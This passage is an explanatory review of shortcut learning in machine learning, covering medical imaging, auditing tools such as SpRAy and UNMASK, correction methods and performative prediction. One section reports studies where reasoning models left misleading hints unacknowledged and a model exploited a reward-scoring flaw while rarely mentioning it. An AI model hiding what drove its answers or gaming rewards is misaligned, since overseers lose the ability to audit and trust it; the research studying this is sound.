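The study showed that information about race is available to models trained to diagnose disease, but not that they use it. Deleting the race column from the data therefore does not prevent them from using it. If doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in one group, a model could learn to repeat the error with only the images as input. An auditor could compare the model's error rates between groups only if the hospital had recorded each patient's group.

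### Reasoning that leaves out the cue

An auditor can read the steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers, but these steps may omit what influenced the answer. Researchers usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the model switches its answer to match the hint, they check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it.

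In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that accumulates over many steps, in which case a reader might not find any single sentence that looks wrong.

In another experiment, closer to shortcut learning, Chen and colleagues trained a model in settings where a scoring flaw gave high rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on almost every prompt, but in most of the settings the text it generated mentioned the exploit less than 2 percent of the time.

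Results from 2026 suggest that the omissions are less common in some newer models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 percent of these cases, neither the reasoning nor the final answer acknowledged the hint. Far more often, the reasoning acknowledged it but the answer did not, so an auditor who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the cases. The share of cases in which only the reasoning acknowledged the hint was 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B.

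The figure of 11.8 percent is not directly comparable with the 2025 results because the models and test conditions differed. The grading method also affects the results. *Lie to Me* (2026) graded the same kind of output in two ways. The share of reasoning rated faithful was 69.7 percent with a language model as judge and 82.6 percent with an automated method based partly on keywords. The two methods differed most on hints that appealed to the user's opinion or an authority, possibly because reasoning can mention a professor's view without making clear that the view decided the answer.

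*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests a different kind of influence by inserting text into a model's reasoning. The text was an instruction to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein, with a reason that was either mild, such as the use of his name by pseudo-scientific groups, or extreme, such as hatred of humans. The inserted text changed the models' answers, but the models tended not to disclose it when asked.

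In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which cue to look for because they had planted it. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut does not know which cue to remove, and so cannot compare the model's answers with and without it. If the model's reasoning never mentions the cue, the auditor also cannot tell from the reasoning whether the model used it.

### Strange relationships can be real

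A relationship that seems to make no sense may still be real, as may be the case with the veery's clutch sizes and the hurricane season. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network that could tell men from women in photographs of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known the difference was visible. The result held in data from two separate sources, so an auditor who dismissed it as absurd would have been wrong.

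A strange relationship is less likely to be real before anyone tests it. Suppose 1 in 100 strange candidates is real, and a test is passed by 80 percent of real relationships and 5 percent of false ones. About 14 percent of the candidates that pass will be real. Among those that pass the same test again on independent data, about 72 percent will be real. Good evidence can therefore overcome a low starting probability, but one successful test is rarely enough.

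A relationship can also make sense and still mislead. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks around lesions. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they found suspicious, perhaps using information that the photograph did not contain. The ink was therefore a good predictor in existing records, but it would be missing if patients sent in photographs before seeing a doctor, which is when such a model would be most useful.

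### Would readable models solve the problem?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build models they can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. Her first objection is that explanations cannot be fully faithful to the original model. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model only 90 percent of the time, users don't know in which cases it disagrees.

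An explanation can match all of a model's predictions without using the same inputs. Rudin considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions even though the model never used race.

Second, she argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than readable ones, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. In Broward County, Florida, a readable model predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs. The readable model has three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

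Rudin suggests why such models may exist in many fields. If a dataset allows many different models with similar accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. D'Amour and colleagues regard this same abundance of models as a danger. The two views are compatible, but a readable model from this collection will not necessarily keep working elsewhere.

Readable models can help auditors find problems in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results led to larger improvements because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

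Someone can read a model and still not know why its inputs predict the outcome. The formula for the earlier two-input rain forecast shows that it relies mainly on the birds, but not whether El Niño drives both the birds and the rain, or whether the link will last another year. Similarly, the three rules for predicting rearrest do not distinguish a tendency to commit crimes from a tendency of the police to arrest young men. Rudin separates explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and her argument is mainly about the first. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for relying on something that works without knowing why.

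Her proposal is therefore strongest where experts know enough about the inputs to recognize a bad one. A doctor will object to "portable scanner" in a formula for pneumonia, but an engineer who sees an unfamiliar bird may not know whether to object. Rudin does allow for models that must obey causal or physical constraints, which would rule out some shortcuts, but only where someone already knows the constraint.

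She also claims that an interpretable model, or even an explanation method, would have exposed the scanner problem in the pneumonia study. The results with hidden signals make this doubtful for explanation methods. Developers also can't switch to interpretable models for every task, because nobody has yet built one that matches a large language model at general conversation or programming.

### Limited access to models and data

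Many auditors cannot inspect the model. COMPAS is proprietary, so when the news organization ProPublica investigated it in 2016, its journalists had to fit their own model to the scores. In their model, race still helped predict the scores after they accounted for age and criminal record. Rudin argues that this does not establish that COMPAS used race, because ProPublica's model was linear and COMPAS appears not to be. If a linear model misjudges the effect of age, and age is correlated with race, part of age's effect can appear as an effect of race. She adds that COMPAS would apparently be easy to understand if its owner published it, so the obstacle to this audit was commercial secrecy rather than complexity.

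During the 2018 wildfires in California, Google displayed air-quality estimates from BreezoMeter that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities, while other sources rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Rudin writes that the public will never find out what went wrong, because the model was proprietary.

With access to the model's outputs, an outsider could change one input at a time and see how the prediction responded, as the engineers can with a false bird count. But this works only for inputs the outsider knows about, and it does not reveal how the developers collected the training data. The main warning sign in the COVID-19 models was that the positive and negative images came from different places. Someone who could only query the model would not have known this. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish routine details about patients, hospitals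 and image processing.

Researchers with full access to a model can still lack the records they need to audit it. Zech and colleagues trained their own networks and had the images, but without more detail about the patients, they could not determine which factors made the predictions depend on the hospital.

The same limits affect audits of language models. Outside researchers often lack the training data, as Shaib and colleagues did for most of the models they tested. Some companies also show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. In the cases Young examined, acknowledgment of the hint often appeared only in the reasoning text.

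In the hypothetical city, the traffic-signal operators might buy their rain forecast from an outside supplier. If the supplier keeps its inputs secret, the operators will receive a probability of rain each day and have no reason to ask whether birds are among those inputs.

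## How can these relationships be detected and removed?

An auditor who can run a model and examine its data can test whether a relationship holds in new data and, separately, whether the model relies on it. If the model relies on a relationship that doesn't hold, developers can retrain the model to rely on it less. Most retraining methods require developers to know what the relationship is, or at least which examples the model gets wrong because of it.

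### Testing at new sites and in new periods

Auditors can split data into training and test sets by place or time instead of at random. For example, they can train a model on every hospital but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. For a forecast, they can train on earlier years and test on later ones.

Testing a model at a new site reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut works differently there. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to recognize breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals. One hospital's images were pinker, and the researchers selected images so that colour matched the diagnosis 98 percent of the time. The network was 99.0 percent accurate on held-out images selected in the same way. Its accuracy fell to 55.3 percent when colour and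 diagnosis were unrelated, even though the images came from the same two hospitals. An auditor therefore needs data in which the suspected link is weaker, and a site already used for training may be able to provide it.

The time this takes depends on the strength of the link. In the earlier two-input rain forecast, the mean squared error is 0.167 while the birds track the rain and 1.28 once they stop. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the auditor would detect a complete break about 92 percent of the time with five new seasons of data. That example assumed a correlation of 0.89 between birds and rain. With the correlation of 0.30 from the El Niño example, the auditor would need about 68 new seasons even to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that the link exists.

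### Changing one input at a time

Entering a false bird count shows how the count affects a single forecast. To measure how much a model relies on the count over many seasons, an auditor can shuffle the bird-count column. Each season then gets another season's bird count but keeps its own pressure and rain. In the two-input forecast, this raises the error to 1.28, the same error that a complete break in the link would produce.

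Pressure and nesting tend to move together in the records, so shuffling creates combinations that never occurred and may be impossible. The model learned nothing about these combinations, and its response to them may be arbitrary. The auditor can avoid this by replacing each bird count with one from a season of similar pressure. In the example, the error then rises only to 0.83, because this test changes only the part of the bird count that pressure does not predict.

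Tests that use unrealistic cases can also make a sound model appear to rely on a spurious correlation. Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026), in *Fairness is Not Flat*, trained a network on US census records to predict whether people had high incomes. When the test gave very large capital gains to people with low incomes, the network changed its prediction in every case. Rodriguez-Alvarez concludes that the network relied entirely on a shortcut. But capital gains are a form of income, so somebody with such large gains would probably have a high income, and the new prediction may be right.

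Images are harder to edit because changing one feature means changing many pixels. A program can search for the smallest change that reverses a model's decision, but it often finds an adversarial example, a faint, noise-like pattern that doesn't show which concepts the model uses. Delzer and Bender used a method that relies on a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to keep the edited images realistic. In one example, the goal was to edit a photograph of an unsmiling person so that a classifier would detect a smile. The method made a watermark in the corner more opaque and left the mouth unchanged, which suggested that the classifier was using the watermark.

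### Clustering explanations with SpRAy

An auditor can't inspect thousands of heat maps one by one. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heat maps so that a person can inspect a few from each group. They used it to discover that a classifier recognized horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

The heat maps usually come from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the network's output and divides it among the units in the layer below, then repeats the division until it reaches the pixels. A unit i receives

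Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i contributes to unit j in the layer above. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2.

SpRAy then calculates how similar the heat maps are to one another. It uses these similarities to place the maps in a space with few dimensions, where similar maps lie close together and may form clusters. One cluster might contain heat maps for photographs in which the network relied on the horse, and another might contain those in which it relied on the tag.

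Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy could identify which images contained a known shortcut.

| Dataset | What the model should recognize | Shortcut | Result with SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Almost all images correct |
| CelebA Smiling | A smile | Opacity of a watermark | Poor, with no usable result for one of two versions |
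| CelebA Blond | Blond hair | Gender | No usable result |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in tissue | Colour of the hospital's images | Mixed |
| Follicles | Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63 to 97 percent correct, depending on the group |

Even these results required a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers plotted the heat maps under many settings and drew the clusters by hand. They knew which shortcut they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced the results.

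Some results counted as failures to detect a shortcut may have revealed a different one. In one version of Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and appeared only in images of healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender treated the bar as a distraction from the colour they were trying to find, but an auditor with no particular shortcut in mind would want to know about it, because a network could use it to recognize healthy tissue.

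### Naming unexpected sounds

With SpRAy, a person has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tried to automate this step for sound without a predefined list of concepts.

The pipeline first silences 100-millisecond segments of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier's output. It keeps the most influential tenth and silences the rest. Six audio-language models, which generate text about sounds, then describe what remains. For each of the six, a text model summarizes the descriptions of 30 recordings as five concepts that distinguish the class from the others. The pipeline keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

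To test this, the researchers chose five pairs of sounds that often occur together, such as applause and laughter. They trained one classifier on applause recordings that all contained laughter and another on applause without laughter, and did the same for the other pairs. They then tested each classifier on recordings with and without the accompanying sound. The score is the average of the share of target recordings that the classifier recognized and the share of other recordings that it rejected.

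| Target | Accompanying sound in training | Score with that sound | Score without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

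The first four classifiers did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that all four had learned the shortcut. The pipeline clearly identified three of the four sounds. The fourth was wind, which only one audio model identified. The voting rule, which is meant to remove false descriptions that come from a single model, therefore removed the correct answer, and the closest concept to get three votes was "continuous sound".

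Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms in six cases. The pipeline did not name the accompanying sound for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use the clock, or for any of the five classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds. But six cases are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. Even if the true rate were 39 percent, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no false alarms in six cases.

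This count also covers only the five sounds the researchers had chosen. For applause without laughter, the pipeline returned "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise" as well as "applause". The researchers think "explosion" misdescribed the applause and "beep" came from fragments of music. They suggest that such concepts could reveal unexpected shortcuts, but did not test whether the classifier relied on them, so an auditor would have to investigate each one. Real shortcuts may also be harder to find than the ones the researchers chose, because in this experiment every training recording of the target contained the accompanying sound.

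### Separating patterns in the data from patterns in use

A pattern can be common in the training data without affecting the model. *UNMASK* describes a tool that checks whether a pattern is common in a text classifier's training data and whether it affects the classifier. The researchers applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they had trained on MultiNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses described earlier.

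The first stage used only the data. GPT-4o received batches of training examples without their labels and proposed 625 patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One pattern returns true if the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or a similar word. Repairing faulty code and removing duplicates left 172 patterns. The tool tested each pattern's association with the labels, corrected for the number of tests, and repeated the test on separate data. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

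The second stage tested whether the classifier relied on a pattern. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another language model checked the label. If the classifier was using negation as a sign of contradiction, for example, removing the negation should lower the probability it gave to the contradiction label. The tool confirmed a pattern if the average drop was statistically significant and exceeded three percentage points.

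Tests on rewritten examples confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The tests used the same examples for both models, so the edits cannot explain the difference. Three patterns involving negation or words such as "always" affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data.

The tenth pattern had the strongest association with a label, yet the tool did not confirm that either model used it. The researchers conclude that a model does not necessarily use a strong association in the data. That is reasonable, but this case is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for negation in general (7.9 points). But the test for negation used 421 pairs of original and rewritten examples, while this one used only 27 and could easily have missed a real effect.

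To check for false alarms, the researchers applied the tool to film reviews. Words such as "excellent" predict a positive review, and the classifier should respond to them. The tool confirmed none of the five such patterns it could test in one dataset and none of the eight in another. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one trained model per dataset. The edits also had to preserve each review's verdict, so the classifier could rely on other words that expressed it.

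A third test used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The tool confirmed all ten of its patterns, but the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", which are a plausible reason to call a comment toxic. The tool can therefore show that a classifier uses a pattern without showing that the pattern is spurious. Many of the edits also removed several patterns at once. When the researchers removed only one at a time, the tool no longer confirmed the pattern for exclamations in BERT.

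The shortcuts in this study were not planted, unlike those in the audio study, but the researchers chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which shortcuts these models used. Papers about those shortcuts appeared years before GPT-4o, so GPT-4o may have proposed some of them from memory. The tool also can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a line of code, such as a topic or writing style.

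### Group distributionally robust optimization

Once developers know the shortcut, they can divide the training examples into groups according to whether it works. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) then minimizes the loss of whichever group does worst, instead of the average loss over all examples:

minimize over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ_{i in g} loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here g is a group, n_g is the number of examples in it, and θ stands for the model's settings. In 2020 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed how to train neural networks this way. Their algorithm gives each group a weight and increases the weights of groups with high losses during training.

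The rain forecast shows both the benefit and the drawback. In the earlier case, the bird count is unrelated to the rain in 5 percent of seasons. The table compares ordinary training, training on equal numbers of both kinds of season, and group DRO, assuming the engineers know which kind each season is and have unlimited data.

| Training method | Weight on pressure | Weight on birds | Error while the link holds | Error when it fails |
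|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Balanced seasons | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Group DRO removes the birds from the forecast completely, because in the exceptional seasons no forecast can do better than one based on pressure alone. This halves the error in those seasons but raises the average error over all seasons from 0.22 to 0.50. The engineers would accept the higher average only if a bad failure mattered much more to them than an ordinary error, or if they expected failures to become more common.

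The method requires a group label for every training example. It can also fail in a large network that memorizes the exceptions, because the algorithm then has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues addressed this by strongly penalizing large weights and stopping training early.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed retraining only the network's last layer, which combines the features into a prediction, on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. This method, called deep feature reweighting, is fast and needs group labels only for that dataset. It cannot help if the earlier layers never learned the core feature, and it may leave some reliance on the shortcut, as in the table's balanced case.

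The patterns that *UNMASK* found can supply the groups without manual labelling. *UNMASK* used them to retrain BERT's last layer on CivilComments, and accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by toxicity and the identity mentioned, rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1 percent with manually labelled groups.

On MultiNLI, the same method lowered BERT's accuracy on the worst group from 62.1 to 37.9 percent. The researchers suggest that the shortcuts there involve patterns spread across all three labels, which a new last layer is too simple to correct. They also tried LEACE, which erases selected features from the network's internal representation. It lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 percentage points, probably because the erased features overlapped with information the task required.

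### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, does not require developers to name the shortcut. They instead divide the data into environments, such as hospitals or decades, in which the shortcut may have different strengths. The method looks for features φ for which one predictor w is the best choice in every environment e:

minimize Σₑ lossₑ(w, φ), such that w minimizes lossₑ(·, φ) for every e

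Suppose the noise in the bird count has a variance of 0.25 in one decade and 1 in the next, while the pressure reading stays equally reliable. The best weight for a forecast from the bird count alone is 0.8 in the first decade and 0.5 in the second. The best weight for a forecast from pressure alone is 0.5 in both. For linear forecasts, the method would therefore keep the pressure reading and discard the bird count.

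If the link between birds and rain is equally strong in both decades, the method will not reject the bird count, even if the link fails the year after. The method can also reject a core feature such as pressure, because the best weight on pressure would change if the city bought a better barometer in the second decade. Developers therefore need environments in which the shortcut's link to the outcome varies and the core feature's link does not, which is hard to arrange without knowing something about both features.

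### Deleting the input

The most direct remedy is to delete the shortcut and retrain the model, but this fails if other inputs carry the same information. Suppose the engineers delete the bird count but keep a record of fish catches that follows it closely, with extra noise of variance 0.25. The retrained model gives fish catches a weight of 0.5 and pressure a weight of 0.25. If the bird count and fish catches both stop being related to rain, the error is 1.00, which is lower than the 1.28 with the bird count included but twice the error of a forecast from pressure alone.

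Rodriguez-Alvarez tested deletion on the census data. The method fits a simple linear model and deletes any input whose weight is more than twice the average, here capital gains. A large weight does not show that an input is spurious, since a real cause can have one too. But the deletion made the network less sensitive to another input, family role. Changing a person's role to "husband" altered 21.18 percent of predictions before the deletion and 7.66 percent after, so the network still relied on an input that reveals gender. This is one small experiment on one real dataset, so the size of the change may not carry over to others.

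Using a penalty to select inputs automatically can be worse. When Rodriguez-Alvarez used a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, the model dropped education and working hours and relied on "husband".

### How well do correction methods work?

Developers of correction methods usually choose their own tests, and the smallest group in these tests often has hundreds of examples. Delzer and Bender compared five methods under harsher conditions, using the image datasets described above. Except for Follicles, each dataset had two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98 percent of the images in both classes, so each class had only eight training images and two validation images where it didn't match. In the asymmetric version, only one class had this imbalance.

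Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, the comparison included three methods based on explanations. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction. Both need labels showing which images contain the shortcut, at least within one class. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates realistic edits that change the network's decision, and a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. CFKD needs no group labels, but it needs a teacher who can judge the edited images.

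The table gives the average accuracy across the four groups for six of the nine dataset versions. The four methods that need group labels used the true labels.

| Dataset | No correction | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
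| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD had the best average in six of the nine versions, but the comparison favoured it. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. The researchers intended this network to stand in for a human expert, who might make more mistakes. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. Even with these advantages, CFKD did not improve results on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, and in the symmetric version its accuracy on the worst group was only 45.9 percent.

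Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every method the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 balanced images correctly, so there were almost no errors to learn from. On Follicles, where each group had 93 images and the network still made mistakes, last-layer retraining came second.

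Developers without the true group labels would need another source of labels. When the researchers used SpRAy's labels instead, most scores fell. On Follicles, RR-ClArC's score dropped from 79.8 to 68.8 percent, below that of the uncorrected network. For CelebA Blond, SpRAy produced no labels good enough to use.

The small validation sets also made it hard to choose settings. With two images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Some methods scored higher with SpRAy's less accurate labels than with the true ones, which suggests that luck influenced the results. The experiments also started from only one trained network per dataset version, so small differences between methods mean little.

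### An audit of the bird count

The engineers already know about the bird count, so they do not need SpRAy or the audio pipeline to discover it. They need to find out how much the forecast depends on it, why it tracks the rain and whether it will continue to do so. An auditor could run these tests:

1. Replace each bird count with one from a season of similar pressure. If the forecasts hardly change, the model makes little use of the count beyond what pressure already tells it. If they change a lot, the model relies on the birds, but this does not show whether it should.
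2. Fix two forecasts in advance, one with the birds and one without, and compare them over new seasons. If the forecast with the birds keeps winning, the link has held so far. A few seasons could expose the failure of a strong link, but would say little about a weak one.
3. Compare changes from one year to the next instead of yearly levels. If the correlation disappears, a shared trend probably produced it. If it remains, a trend is a less likely explanation.
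4. Match this year's rain with next year's bird count. Those birds had not yet nested when the forecast was due, so an equally strong correlation would suggest slow drift in both series.
5. Add an El Niño index to the model. If the weight on the birds falls to nearly zero, the count was mostly a proxy for El Niño, and the engineers can use the index directly. If the weight stays high, the birds carry other information or the match is a coincidence.
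6. Test the count against rain in other cities. If El Niño is the common cause, the correlation should be stronger where El Niño affects the rain. A similar correlation in cities that it does not affect would count against this explanation.
7. Delete the bird count and try to predict it from the remaining inputs. If this works well, the model can still use the same information through a proxy.

None of these tests would show that nesting causes rain, since only intervening on the birds could test that directly. Several also need enough data. If the link fails 5 percent of the time, the engineers' 30 seasons of records would include only one or two exceptions. That is too few for group DRO or balanced retraining, so if the count fails the audit, their realistic option is to remove it and check the remaining inputs for proxies.

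## When is it safe to act on a predictor whose cause is unknown?

Whether it is safe depends partly on whether the decision can change the outcome that the model predicts. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two decisions about rain. A commuter who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, but a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether the dance causes rain.

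### Umbrellas and rain dances

Suppose carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of inconvenience for the commuter and getting wet is 5. The commuter should take the umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above 0.2, wherever that probability comes from. The policymaker needs two probabilities of rain, one with the dance and one without, and past records can be misleading. If people usually dance when clouds are gathering, it will rain more often after dances than on other days, even if dancing has no effect.

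Kleinberg and colleagues express the difference in a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff. The effect of a small change in the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term on the right is the direct effect of the decision with the outcome held fixed. Its size depends on Y, because an umbrella is useful in rain and a burden in sunshine, so the commuter has to predict Y to calculate it. The second term is the value of a change in the outcome multiplied by how much the decision changes the outcome. That last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is a causal effect, and a model can predict Y very accurately without showing how large that effect is.

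Umbrellas don't affect the rain, so the second term is zero for the commuter. The first term is zero for the rain dance because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the dance has no direct effect on the payoff. When only the first term matters, a model needs low prediction error, but its weights need not measure causal effects. The hypothetical rain forecast is such a case, because changing a traffic signal does not change the weather.

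Many decisions involve both terms. Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The researchers used 3,305 variables from insurance claims to predict which patients would die between one and 12 months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused them, and including them would have brought in the causal term.

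Among the 10 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24 percent died in that period, compared with about 4 percent of all patients. In a simulation, giving the high-risk patients' operations to lower-risk patients avoided 10,512 futile procedures a year. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived, so deciding whom to treat is hard even with a good prediction.

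In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They concluded that each would produce large benefits at no net cost to the government. They called for more development and careful evaluation, but did not claim that governments should necessarily expand these programmes.

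However, weather is an imperfect example of prediction without causal knowledge. The commuter can decide without knowing what causes rain, but the forecast relies heavily on that knowledge. Traditional forecasters use equations for how air, heat and moisture move, and even the newer AI models get much of their training data from reconstructions of past weather made with physics-based models.

### Asthma and pneumonia

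A pneumonia study from the 1990s shows what can happen when people overlook the causal term. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One system learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

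The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The records therefore showed their risk with intensive care, but the hospital needed to know their risk without it.

Suppose that 5 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 percent would die at home, while 11 percent of other patients die. A model trained on the records would correctly predict a 5 percent risk of death for asthma patients. If the hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8 percent, deaths among its asthma patients would quadruple. The hospital would be treating ∂Y/∂X₀ in the formula as zero, even though admission strongly affects survival.

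Neural networks were the most accurate models in the study, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for the simpler logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma rule too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they didn't know what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression because they could read its weights and change the one for asthma.

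Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of the patients, and it learned the same rule. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too received earlier or more intensive care. The researchers suggest removing the asthma term or changing it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But removing it would treat asthma as harmless, and researchers can't use the records to work out how much asthma should raise the risk if nearly all the asthma patients received intensive care.

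*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract that retells the story, presents the explanation more cautiously. The doctors said asthma patients had "probably" gone straight to hospital or intensive care. They also suggested that people with asthma notice breathing problems sooner and seek help earlier. The advantage from seeking help earlier might remain even if the hospital changed its admission policy, so the explanation doesn't show how dangerous the rule would have been.

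The original model may still suit other uses. Caruana (2022) describes it as a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. The 5 percent figure is the right one for an insurer estimating deaths under existing care, provided that the estimate does not affect that care.

### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. Suppose an app forecasts the delay on a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high. If the actual delay is 30 minutes minus half the forecast, a forecast of 30 minutes produces a delay of 15. Retraining on that result gives a forecast of 15 and a delay of 22.5. With further retraining, both approach 20 minutes, where the forecast matches the delay it produces.

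If drivers respond more strongly, so that the delay is 30 minutes minus 1.5 times the forecast, each round of retraining moves the forecast further from the value at which it would match the delay. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions, one of which is that the model has a small enough effect on the data. Even then, a stable forecast may not be the one that produces the shortest delays.

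Performative effects can also make a harmful model look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has given radiotherapy to all patients near the end of life. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, which makes the model's predictions look more accurate.

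With some made-up numbers, assume that the two kinds of tumour are equally common:

| Policy | Six-month survival, slow-growing | Six-month survival, fast-growing | Overall survival | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Treat slow-growing tumours only | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

Withholding treatment under the new policy kills patients, but it also raises the AUC because it widens the difference in survival that the model uses to rank them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen even with just two groups of patients and one treatment. Conversely, if doctors give effective preventive medicine to people with a high predicted risk of heart attack, fewer of those people have heart attacks and the model appears to get worse.

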